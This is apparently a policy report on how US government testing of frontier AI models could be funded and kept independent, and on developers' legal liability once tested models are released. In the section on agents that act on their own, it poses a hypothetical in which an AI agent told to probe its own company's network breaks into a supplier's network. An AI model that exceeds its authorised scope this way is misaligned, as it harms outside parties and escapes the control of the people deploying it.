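A developer might be willing to pay for a faster test, but federal law limits what an agency can accept. Congress controls spending partly by keeping agencies from raising money elsewhere.

The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated. If the center pays a developer for model usage and an automated test attack uses up the year's remaining money over a September weekend, officials cannot let the attack continue and ask Congress to settle the bill later. An official who knowingly and willfully breaks this rule commits a crime.

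The Act also bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies involving human life or the protection of property. One purpose is to stop people from working unasked and then demanding payment. Government lawyers generally allow free work if the provider agrees in writing beforehand not to ask for money. A developer that lends the center an engineer would therefore be wise to sign such an agreement.

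If Congress let funding lapse, most of the center's staff would have to stop work and could not volunteer to finish a test. The exception for emergencies would let them continue a review only if officials decided that stopping would endanger life or property. Officials might make that case for a model that had just broken into a simulated hospital network, but hardly for a routine test. The developer could still release the model on schedule.

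The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury. If a developer sent the center $1 million to hire more testers, the center ordinarily could not spend it. Congress can make exceptions. For instance, the draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would let the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, keep and use $12 million in fees.

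The statute on CRADAs makes another exception, which lets a federal laboratory accept its partner's money and keep it for the joint work. A developer could therefore pay for testers at the center under a CRADA. The laboratory still cannot pay its partner, so the center could not pay for the developer's engineers. A memorandum of understanding does not create the same exception, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably cannot fund the center's tests under their memoranda alone.

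Free access to a model fits these rules fairly easily. When a developer lets the center use its model for an agreed test, neither side pays the other, and the developer is arguably covering only the cost of its own part of a joint project. A written promise not to charge for the access would remove most of the remaining doubt.

Computing credits, which are prepaid allowances for cloud computing, are a harder case. A credit that works only on the developer's model during the test is little different from free access. But if the center could use the credit to test a Chinese model, the developer would be paying for something the center would normally buy with its appropriation. Government auditors call this augmenting an appropriation, and an agency needs legal authority to do it. The Commerce Department is allowed to accept gifts of property to support its work, and that authority might cover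 credits, but a CRADA would be safer. It is not publicly known which of these routes, if any, covers the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised during the Fable 5 dispute.

Money can move more freely within the government because the Economy Act lets one agency buy work from another. The NSA, for example, could pay the center to run a test. IFP considers such arrangements a stopgap that could not support even its limited version of the center.

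### What a delay costs

For a large developer, a delay could easily cost more than everything described so far. The cost depends on how many days the review adds beyond the testing the company would do anyway.

Suppose a new model would bring in $10 million a day in extra sales, or about $3.65 billion a year. This figure leaves out sales that the company's older models would have made anyway. Suppose also that the government uses the full 30 days the order allows, and that general sales start that much later if the company was otherwise ready to release. The sales the company misses during the delay are then:

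Extra daily sales × 30 days × (1 − overlap)

The overlap is the share of the 30 days when the company would have been testing or preparing the model even without the review. The last column assumes that running the model would have cost half of the sales revenue, an expense the company avoids while the model is off the market.

| Overlap | Days of added delay | Missed sales | Missed sales minus running costs |
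|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | $300 million | $150 million |
| 50% | 15 | $150 million | $75 million |
| 80% | 6 | $60 million | $30 million |
| 100% | 0 | $0 | $0 |

On these assumptions, one day of added delay costs the developer as much in sales as the center receives in a year. The developer may therefore care far more about whether testers are ready on the first day than about the price of the test. If extra sales were only $1 million a day, every dollar figure in the table would be a tenth as large, but the overlap would have the same effect.

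The table may overstate or understate the loss, depending on what customers do. If they wait a month and then stay a month longer, the developer loses little more than the interest on their payments. If they sign long contracts with a rival, the developer could lose them for years. The rival would then gain some of what the developer lost, and that part would not be a loss to the economy as a whole.

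No developer has published its overlap. The closest public example is GPT-5.6, whose limited launch began on 26 June 2026, at least 12 days before OpenAI could launch it broadly. If OpenAI had otherwise been ready to sell the model to everyone, a 12-day wait at the assumed $10 million a day would have cost it $120 million in sales, less whatever the first partners paid.

A developer can increase the overlap between the government's testing and its own by sharing an early version of the model while its staff are still testing. Results from an early version may not hold for the finished model, so a sensible compromise would be to run the slow tests early and repeat only the most important ones on the final model.

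Time spent on repairs should be counted separately from time spent on testing. If testers find a serious flaw on the 28th day and the company takes two weeks to fix it, the release is delayed by more than the length of the review. Attributing all of that delay to testing would be unfair, because the company might have had to fix the same flaw after release, when customers were already using the model and attackers might have found the flaw too.

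## Ways to pay for testing and their effect on independence

Taxpayers now pay the government's testing costs, while developers pay their own, including the cost of any delay. If Congress wanted more testing, it could fund it from general taxation, charge each developer a fee, collect a levy from the whole industry, or leave the work to private auditors hired by the developers. The choice may affect the results, because testers have a reason to please whoever controls their income.

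| Arrangement | Who ends up paying | Small developers | New legislation | What the tester gains by pleasing the payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers | Pay nothing for the test | Only the yearly appropriation | A bigger budget from the White House and Congress |
| Fee for each test | The developer's owners, and its customers if it can raise prices | Bear the heaviest burden for their size, unless Congress exempts them | Needed in most cases for the agency to keep the money | Repeat business, if testing is voluntary |
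| Industry levy | Developers and some of their customers | Pay little if the levy depends on sales | Needed | Little from one company, more from the industry as a whole |
| Private auditor | The developer and some of its customers | May struggle to afford one | Needed only for licensing or compulsory audits | The next contract |

IFP's $84 million version of a larger center would cost taxpayers about 25 cents a year per US resident. Tax funding also lets the center test models whose developers would never pay for testing, such as Chinese open-weight models. However, politicians decide the funding each year, and they may have their own reasons to welcome or dislike a result.

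### Fees for drug reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1993. In fiscal 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. A company with fewer than 500 employees can usually get the fee for its first application waived. Industry fees fund nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

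The FDA used the fees to hire reviewers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that the rate of withdrawals for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved at least 140,000 years of life and led to the loss of at most 56,000.

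The deadlines that came with the fees look more worrying. Every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the FDA negotiates targets for review times with the industry. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Downing and colleagues (2017) also found that, among 222 new treatments approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved close to a deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety problems.

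This is better evidence against tight deadlines than against fees. The NSA, which is funded by taxes, could rush a 30-day review of an AI model in the same way. But a company that pays millions for a review will expect an answer by a certain date, so fees and deadlines are hard to separate.

Fees can also distort what an agency works on. For the first ten years of its drug fee program, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing applications but not on monitoring drugs for harm after approval. An AI center that depended on fees for pre-release tests might similarly neglect models already released.

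The biggest difference between FDA fees and a fee for AI testing is that drug companies have to pay, because they can't sell a new drug without FDA approval. An AI developer can legally skip the Commerce center's test, and a fee would give it one more reason to do so. Developers also update their models far more often than drug companies change their drugs, so if the center charged for each new model, a developer might call its next one an update to avoid the fee.

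### Billing nuclear companies by the hour

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, except for some activities that Congress excludes. In fiscal 2025 it billed most applicants $318 per hour of staff time spent on their applications. It also charges an annual fee of about $5 million for each operating power reactor. Congress still sets the agency's total budget, and the fees reduce the taxpayers' share of it, so the NRC gains little by pleasing any one applicant.

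A company billed by the hour pays less if its application is clear and complete, because a muddled one takes longer to review. A developer could likewise pay less for testing if it gave testers good documentation and a working setup. Twelve testers working on a model for six weeks would spend 2,880 hours, which would cost about $916,000 at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rate of about $318 an hour. That is about 0.002% of annual sales for a developer with sales of $50 billion, but almost 2% for one with sales of $50 million. Congress tried to ease a similar burden on companies developing advanced reactors, and their hourly rate fell to $148 in October 2025.

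The NRC can spread its general costs over more than 90 reactors, whose owners cannot leave the system without shutting the reactors down. Only five developers had announced testing agreements with the Commerce center by May 2026. If they shared its general costs equally and one dropped out, each of the others would pay a quarter more, and another might then leave.

### A levy on the industry

A compulsory levy would remove the financial reason to decline testing, because a developer would have to pay whether or not it took part. The FDA's tobacco center is funded this way. Manufacturers and importers pay all its costs, $712 million a year, roughly in proportion to their market share, so a company can't save money by avoiding an inspection.

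Congress would have to pass a law to create such a levy. An agency can already charge for some services under a 1952 statute, but the money normally goes to the Treasury. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court read that statute as allowing charges for benefits to the company that pays, not to the public. The center would therefore have trouble using it to charge for protecting the country from hackers.

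Companies could also set up a fund themselves. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that leading companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each at the time. $50 million is five times the Commerce center's yearly allocation. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, and no assessor could assess the same company indefinitely.

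A fund that charges developers based on their capital spending would remove the direct payment from developer to assessor. But capital spending is an odd basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computing could pay much less than one that builds data centers, even if its models were just as dangerous. A levy on AI sales would treat them more equally, though it would miss a developer that gives away open weights and sells nothing. If the fund were voluntary, one or two large companies could threaten to leave whenever they disliked a report.

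### Private auditors

Brundage (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, but as of November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' promises, according to ABC News.

Auditing is the best-known case of businesses choosing and paying their own examiners. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Koivula and Tlaie blame Andersen's fear of losing a valuable client. Congress later barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also set up a board to inspect auditors, funded mostly by a levy on public companies.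 Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets qualified employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that ending the practice would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system acted on faulty readings from a single sensor and pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development without fully explaining the change to the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents who did certification work for Boeing reported signs of undue pressure. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve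 the people who do this work and barred managers from interfering with them.

An outside AI auditor is more independent of the developer than a Boeing employee was of Boeing. But the FAA had detailed safety standards, decades of crash records and the power to ground a plane. AI auditors have no agreed standard for how safe a model must be, and under the accord they cannot stop a release. If the auditor did not test the final version, a developer could also fail to disclose a late change to the model, as Boeing did with its flight-control system.

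One experiment suggests that changing how auditors are hired and paid can make their reports much more accurate. In Gujarat, in western India, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. The approach would also be harder to apply to AI, because repeating months of AI testing is much harder than rechecking a pollution reading, and few organisations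 are good enough at AI testing to be included in a random assignment.

### Should developers or taxpayers pay?

The usual argument for charging developers is an analogy with pollution. If a factory poisons a river and the public pays for the clean-up, the factory's products are too cheap and it has little reason to pollute less. Likewise, checking a model that could help someone break into a hospital's network is part of the cost of selling it, and the company selling it expects to keep the profits.

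A flat fee does little to encourage safety, because a careful developer pays as much as a careless one. Hourly billing would encourage it more, since a model with many faults needs more testing. But a very capable model also needs more testing, so its developer would pay more even if the model's safeguards were excellent.

The argument for funding tests through taxes is that national security is a public good, which means that protecting one person doesn't reduce anyone else's protection and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. A test that keeps a power station running protects people who have never used the model. The developer can't charge them for that protection, so it would probably buy too little testing if funding were voluntary.

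Because testing is a public good, voluntary payments for it will fall short. That alone doesn't justify charging taxpayers, since a compulsory levy on developers would also fund it. The case for taxpayer funding is stronger for work that no particular American developer made necessary, such as testing Chinese models or studying how hackers use AI.

Suppose an agency spends $100,000 checking the safeguards of an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, and $500,000 running the model against the agency's own networks and repairing the holes it finds. The developer should arguably pay for the safeguard check, because the agency would not need it if nobody planned to release the model.

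The developer has a much weaker duty to pay the other $500,000. The security holes were already in the government's networks, and foreign hackers might have found them without the model. If the agency had bought the same service from a security company, taxpayers would have paid for it. The public might even owe the developer something for the use of its model.

The developer did make the repairs more urgent, though, if it was about to sell the model to thousands of people who could use it to look for the same holes. One way to divide the bill is for taxpayers to cover what the agency would have spent if the developer had cancelled the release, and for the developer to cover the extra cost of hurrying. The agency and the developer would have to agree on the division before the test, because afterward each would have a reason to exaggerate the other's share.

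As long as testing is voluntary, charging for each test is a bad way to collect the developers' share of the cost, even if it is fair, because only the companies that cooperate would pay. A levy on all frontier developers would avoid this, with taxpayers funding tests done for the government's own defence and tests of foreign models, but Congress would have to approve it.

### Independence from the White House

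Every arrangement described so far could protect testers from the industry and still leave them dependent on the president. The clearest account of this problem is an Associated Press report published by ABC News on 8 November 2026. Two former officials said in it that the Commerce center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for people who still worked there.

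The White House responded with a general statement about the Super Intelligence Force and keeping the American lead in the technology. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the account. In October, according to Reuters, a White House official had brought up coordination problems when The Information asked about the planned move of three senior officials.

Several agencies now test models and could send a developer conflicting requests, so it is reasonable to coordinate them. White House staff could do this through a public order that states who decides what. An informal arrangement may leave few records, which makes it harder for Congress to examine, and the center's staff may not know whether they can refuse a request.

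No evidence has emerged that the White House changed a test result, but officials can influence testing without doing so, by deciding which models to test or whether to publish the results. They have already paused the center's reports. An administration that wants American companies to lead might play down a dangerous finding about one of them, or exaggerate a minor finding about a company it was in conflict with. The Defense Department was in a dispute with Anthropic for much of 2026.

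The center never had much legal protection from such pressure. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary works for the president, and its director has no fixed term. Fees would not change that. The president can dismiss the FDA's commissioner even though the agency gets nearly half of its money from industry.

### Proposals for a different structure

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, tries to deal with both kinds of dependence by proposing a federal clearinghouse. It would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. The paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so Congress should have agencies oversee private testers instead of relying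 on officials to do all the tests. Siegel Singh, one of the critics in the Associated Press report, called there for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

The clearinghouse would take the choice of auditor away from the developer, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is valuable. In *Accounting's Big Lie*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight considers a similar reform for company accounts, in which a regulator, a stock exchange or an insurer would assign the auditors. But because the AI fee is optional, a developer that expected a harsh report could decline to join. The president's appointees could also influence the clearinghouse through its decisions on accreditation, although it would be harder for them to pressure a dozen private auditors than one small office.

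The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would instead have the government license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, for developers to hire. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, warns that these auditors could end up approving models without real scrutiny because the companies they examine would pay them. An auditor whose report took a client's model off the market might also struggle to find other clients.

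Sexton notes that the bill leaves the decision to suspend a model to a political appointee, and that private auditors would have more trouble than an agency getting classified information. He would accept either licensed auditors or the Commerce center as the main reviewer, as long as review was mandatory and the center had at least $100 million a year. Mandatory review would make fees more workable, since developers could no longer avoid them by skipping the test.

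Anthropic also supports licensed outside evaluators and pooled funding, according to fathomai's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a newsletter post that favours private verification. Large developers can afford such a system more easily than small ones, so how the fund would divide its costs deserves close attention.

An earlier federal proposal would have kept more of the work in government. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, recommended federal help for independent auditors, such as data, computing and access to models. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* also recommended that the government build its own capacity to test models, as a backstop if private audits fell short. That would cost more than relying on auditors alone, but it would let officials repeat a test if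 they doubted the results.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers check the government's classified standards. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, the agency whose standards they would be checking. A center that criticised the NSA's benchmark too sharply might worry about its next contract, much as a private auditor would.

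## Developers' liability after a tested model is released

A careful, independent test can miss a danger, and a developer can release a model despite a warning. If the model then helps someone commit a crime, the victim will probably seek compensation from the developer, because the criminal may be unknown, abroad or unable to pay. Liability is a legal duty to pay for such harm. In the United States it comes mainly from tort law, the rules on civil wrongs that state courts have developed case by case, so a developer could be liable in one state and not in another. No court appears to have decided a case about harm from a model that the government had tested, so lawyers must reason from cases about cars, medical devices and tugboats.

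### Negligence

Most claims against a developer would probably be for negligence. The plaintiff has to prove that the developer had a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused harm of a kind courts compensate.

Duty is hard to establish when a user misuses a model, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals. OpenAI has relied on this rule in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, arguing that it could not have foreseen the attack and did not have to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer whose model helped a hacker could argue the same. The victim would answer that the developer created the danger by selling a capable hacking tool with weak safeguards, and that it had a duty even if it did not know which customer would misuse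 the tool.

Judges sometimes explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Juries seldom do the sum, but they weigh the same things.

The plaintiff also has to name a precaution the developer should have taken. An essay in Noema argues that developers are liable only if they leave out well-established precautions that would provably have prevented the harm. Few AI safeguards are old enough to be well established. But the essay may be a little too pessimistic about victims' chances. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for going to sea without working radios, even though most tugs had none. The court reasoned that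 a whole industry can be careless.

A developer can dispute causation in two ways. It can argue that the criminal would have got the same help elsewhere. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic similarly reported that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities. The developer can also argue that the criminal's own choice caused the harm, but courts usually reject this argument if the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that very crime. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to the owner of a tiger in an unlocked cage, who never meant the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could.

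Many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a hacked business's claim depends heavily on the kind of damage it suffered. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let shops near a huge gas leak recover the income they lost when residents moved away. If an attacker wrecked a business's own computers, that business would have a better claim than those shops, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

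### Product liability

A company that sells a defective product can be liable to anyone the product injures, including people who never bought it. A product may be defective because one copy was built wrongly, the design is unsafe, or the warnings are inadequate. Makers are liable for a badly built copy even if they were careful. For a bad design, many states require the plaintiff to show that a safer and practical design was available, which makes the claim much like a negligence claim.

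The most promising claim against an AI developer is that the model's design was defective. A plaintiff might argue that a stricter filter would have stopped the attack. The developer would reply that a stricter filter also blocks useful work, as Anthropic found when it retrained its classifier after the Fable 5 dispute. The attacker's criminal purpose is not a complete defense, because makers usually have to design for misuse they can foresee. Warnings are less relevant, because warning an attacker does not protect the hospital being attacked.

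It is also unclear whether a model is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and so rejected a suit by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia. In 2020 another appeals court held that a program for estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

A federal judge in Florida was more willing to let such a claim go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. The mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot had sued its maker. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. If other courts follow the ruling, a hacking victim would have a stronger claim over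 a missing filter, which is part of the design, than over the attack code the model wrote, which a developer might call speech.

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give victims stronger protections.

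### Agents that act on their own

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to look for security flaws in the company's own network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network. The supplier can't sue the agent, because the law does not treat software as a person. For the same reason, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their staff commit at work does not clearly apply. The supplier has to point to a careless decision by people at the developer or at the company that used the agent. There are few precedents for dividing the blame between them, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

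The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is of little help because it requires proof of intent. It lets some victims sue, but it specifically excludes claims for negligent software design. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted and that "no one could be liable under current law". Weil is right about cases where the developer and the user both took reasonable care and the agent did damage anyway, but in other cases someone could be liable for negligence, which does not require intent.

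Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that the harm was unforeseeable, and the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

### Newer suits and bills

Plaintiffs are bringing more cases, though most concern what a chatbot told its user. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares them with the states' earlier claims against Meta. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. That suit is closer to a hacking case because the intended victim was not the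 user. Florida wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, which would prevent harm rather than compensate for it, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

State laws on frontier models offer victims limited help. The California law that requires developers to publish risk assessments allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can seek them. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027. A victim could still use a developer's published promises as evidence of what the company thought reasonable.

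The AI Agent Accountability Act is the bill in Congress that deals most directly with hacking. Hawley, one of its two sponsors, argued that if a product were to "crash a hospital ER", its makers should be responsible, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would amend the hacking law, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures against it. A government test that found strong hacking skills would do much to prove that the developer knew.

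Early reports differed on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described the bill the next day as a plan.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue when an AI agent harms them, and would hold the developer responsible even if it had taken reasonable care (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A good test result would then be a much weaker defence, because the case would no longer depend on whether the developer had been careful.

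Two other drafts could reduce what victims can claim under state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. A House draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law does not target AI, so it would probably survive the House draft, although developers might argue otherwise.

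Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), summarising a Reuters report. Trump could veto any of these bills that Congress passes.

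### Passing a test

A developer might argue that it acted reasonably because government experts tested its model and found nothing alarming. A jury could well find this persuasive, because the testers had no financial interest in the release and may have known about threats that the developer did not.

A government test result covers only what the testers examined. A cyber evaluation is no evidence that the developer took care over biological weapons, and a test of an early version may not apply to the finished model. It is also doubtful that a model can "pass" these tests. The NSA's benchmark measures how well a model hacks, so a model below the threshold is less dangerous in that respect but might still have poor safeguards. The Commerce center has not published a standard that a model must meet.

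Courts usually treat compliance with a compulsory safety standard as evidence of care, not as a full defence, because many standards are minimums and the maker may know of a danger that the regulator missed. A developer that submitted its model to a voluntary test but met no official standard can hardly expect more protection.

Two Supreme Court cases about medical devices show when federal review blocks a state claim. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a faulty pacemaker. The FDA had cleared the device because it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, a review that averaged about 20 hours. The Court let the suit go ahead because the agency had not required any particular design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the FDA had given a catheter full premarket approval, which averaged about 1,200 hours. The Court held that federal law barred the patient's claims because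 they would have imposed safety requirements different from the FDA's.

A thorough AI test could take more than 1,200 hours and still not protect the developer from state tort claims the way FDA approval protected the device maker in *Riegel*. The patient lost because Congress had written a clause overriding different state requirements for devices, and because the FDA had approved a specific design that the maker could not change freely. Executive Order 14409 has no such clause, and an executive order probably could not override state tort law without authority from Congress. Congress wrote no similar clause for prescription drugs, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court let a patient sue over an inadequate warning even though the FDA had approved the drug and its label.

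### Receiving a warning

A warning from testers is likely to matter more in court than a clean result, because a developer with a written report of a danger can't easily claim that it was unforeseeable.

A warning from testers can change whether a developer is negligent under the negligence formula. Suppose a filter would cost $2 million a year and prevent two thirds of attacks that would each do $300 million of damage. If the developer reasonably puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 0.6%, the filter reduces it by 0.4 percentage points and prevents $1.2 million of expected harm a year. That is less than the filter costs, so leaving it out is reasonable. Then testers show that the model is much better at hacking than the developer thought, and the estimate rises to 3%. The filter would now reduce the chance by 2 percentage points and prevent $6 million of expected harm a year, which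 is more than it costs, so leaving it out would be careless.

Ignoring a warning can also lead to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, but the company sold the car without making cheap improvements.

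A developer has some good arguments when test results are used against it. Testers often attack a version without safeguards, so a report that this version wrote working attack code doesn't prove that the public version would. A warning that the model is good at hacking is also too vague to show engineers what to fix, unlike a warning that a specific instruction gets past the filter. And a developer that fixed a flaw after testers reported it has evidence of care that an untested rival lacks.

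A more general objection is that developers will avoid being warned if warnings count against them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as an incentive to look for risks before release. Liability can have that effect because a developer is also liable for dangers it *should* have discovered. But a company's lawyers might still prefer a private test, whose results they can try to keep confidential, to a government test that leaves a record in a federal agency. The incentive to test is strongest where courts expect developers to know what their models can do, because not knowing about a danger then doesn't reduce their liability.

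### Refusing a test

A developer that turned down a free test by federal experts may look careless. If most of its rivals accept such tests, a plaintiff can present testing as normal industry practice, and *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that a jury could expect a developer to accept a test even if most companies refuse.

This is the weakest of the three arguments about testing. The government calls the review voluntary, and a developer may have sensible reasons to decline, such as vague terms or the risk of a leak. It may also have hired a private group that tests the same abilities just as well. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers after American officials reportedly asked it to wait. A jury that heard only that Anthropic had withheld the model from a government safety institute would get the wrong impression.

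Causation is an even bigger obstacle for the plaintiff, who would have to show that the government test the developer declined would probably have found the relevant flaw and that the developer would have fixed it in time. That is plausible for a simple jailbreak that testers find in every similar model, but much less so for a complicated attack that took criminals six months to invent. A judge could also exclude evidence of the refusal if they thought it would prejudice the jury more than inform it. The refusal would carry more weight if the company's emails showed that it had declined because it expected a bad result.

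### Why a voluntary test gives no immunity

Immunity is a rule that bars a claim against someone who might otherwise be liable. A testing agreement cannot create immunity for harm to outsiders, because a developer and an agency cannot waive the rights of an outsider such as a hospital. An official's favorable statement does not create immunity either. Lutnick's statement about approving Fable 5, for example, concerned an export restriction, not a claim for damages.

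The government contractor defence can protect a company that builds what the government ordered. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned. His father blamed the escape hatch, which opened outward and would not open against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor told the government about dangers that it knew of but the government did not.

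A developer selling its own model to the public would almost certainly fail the first requirement, because it chose the design itself. Adding a filter that testers suggested would not help much, since advice is not an approved specification. The defence fits better if the NSA orders a special hacking model and specifies how it must work, and someone then sues over the design. Even then, the defence probably would not cover the commercial model that the special one was based on.

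Congress can give a test legal weight. One Senate bill on consumer AI agents, S. 5051, would presume that a developer complied with the bill's rules if a recognised body had certified its agent (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An opponent could still rebut that presumption, so it would protect developers much less than immunity, but more than the federal review does now. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* described doubts about whether developers gain enough from the review to make it effective.

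### Getting test findings into court

A victim who sues could probably get a test report more easily from the developer than from the government. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The developer cannot refuse just because a report contains trade secrets, though the judge can limit who reads it. FOIA's exemptions do not apply to documents a company has to produce in a lawsuit, because they only limit what agencies have to release to the public.

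Evidence is harder to get from the government. A state court generally cannot force a federal agency to produce documents or witnesses. A federal court can, but Commerce Department staff need approval from the department's lawyers before they testify about their work, and a judge may hesitate to make a small testing center supply expert witnesses.

Once the plaintiff has the report, the developer might object that it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of its truth. The objection fails if the plaintiff uses the report only to show that the developer had received a warning. To prove that the model was dangerous, the plaintiff could rely on a federal exception for findings from official investigations. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the exception covers investigators' conclusions as well as bare facts, if they are trustworthy. A report that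 gave the number of attempts and the model's exact version would be much easier to defend as trustworthy than a short email saying the model looked worrying.

If a test finding is classified, the government can intervene in a private lawsuit and invoke the state secrets privilege, which excludes evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows sued over a military plane crash. The Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report they had requested without any judge reading it.

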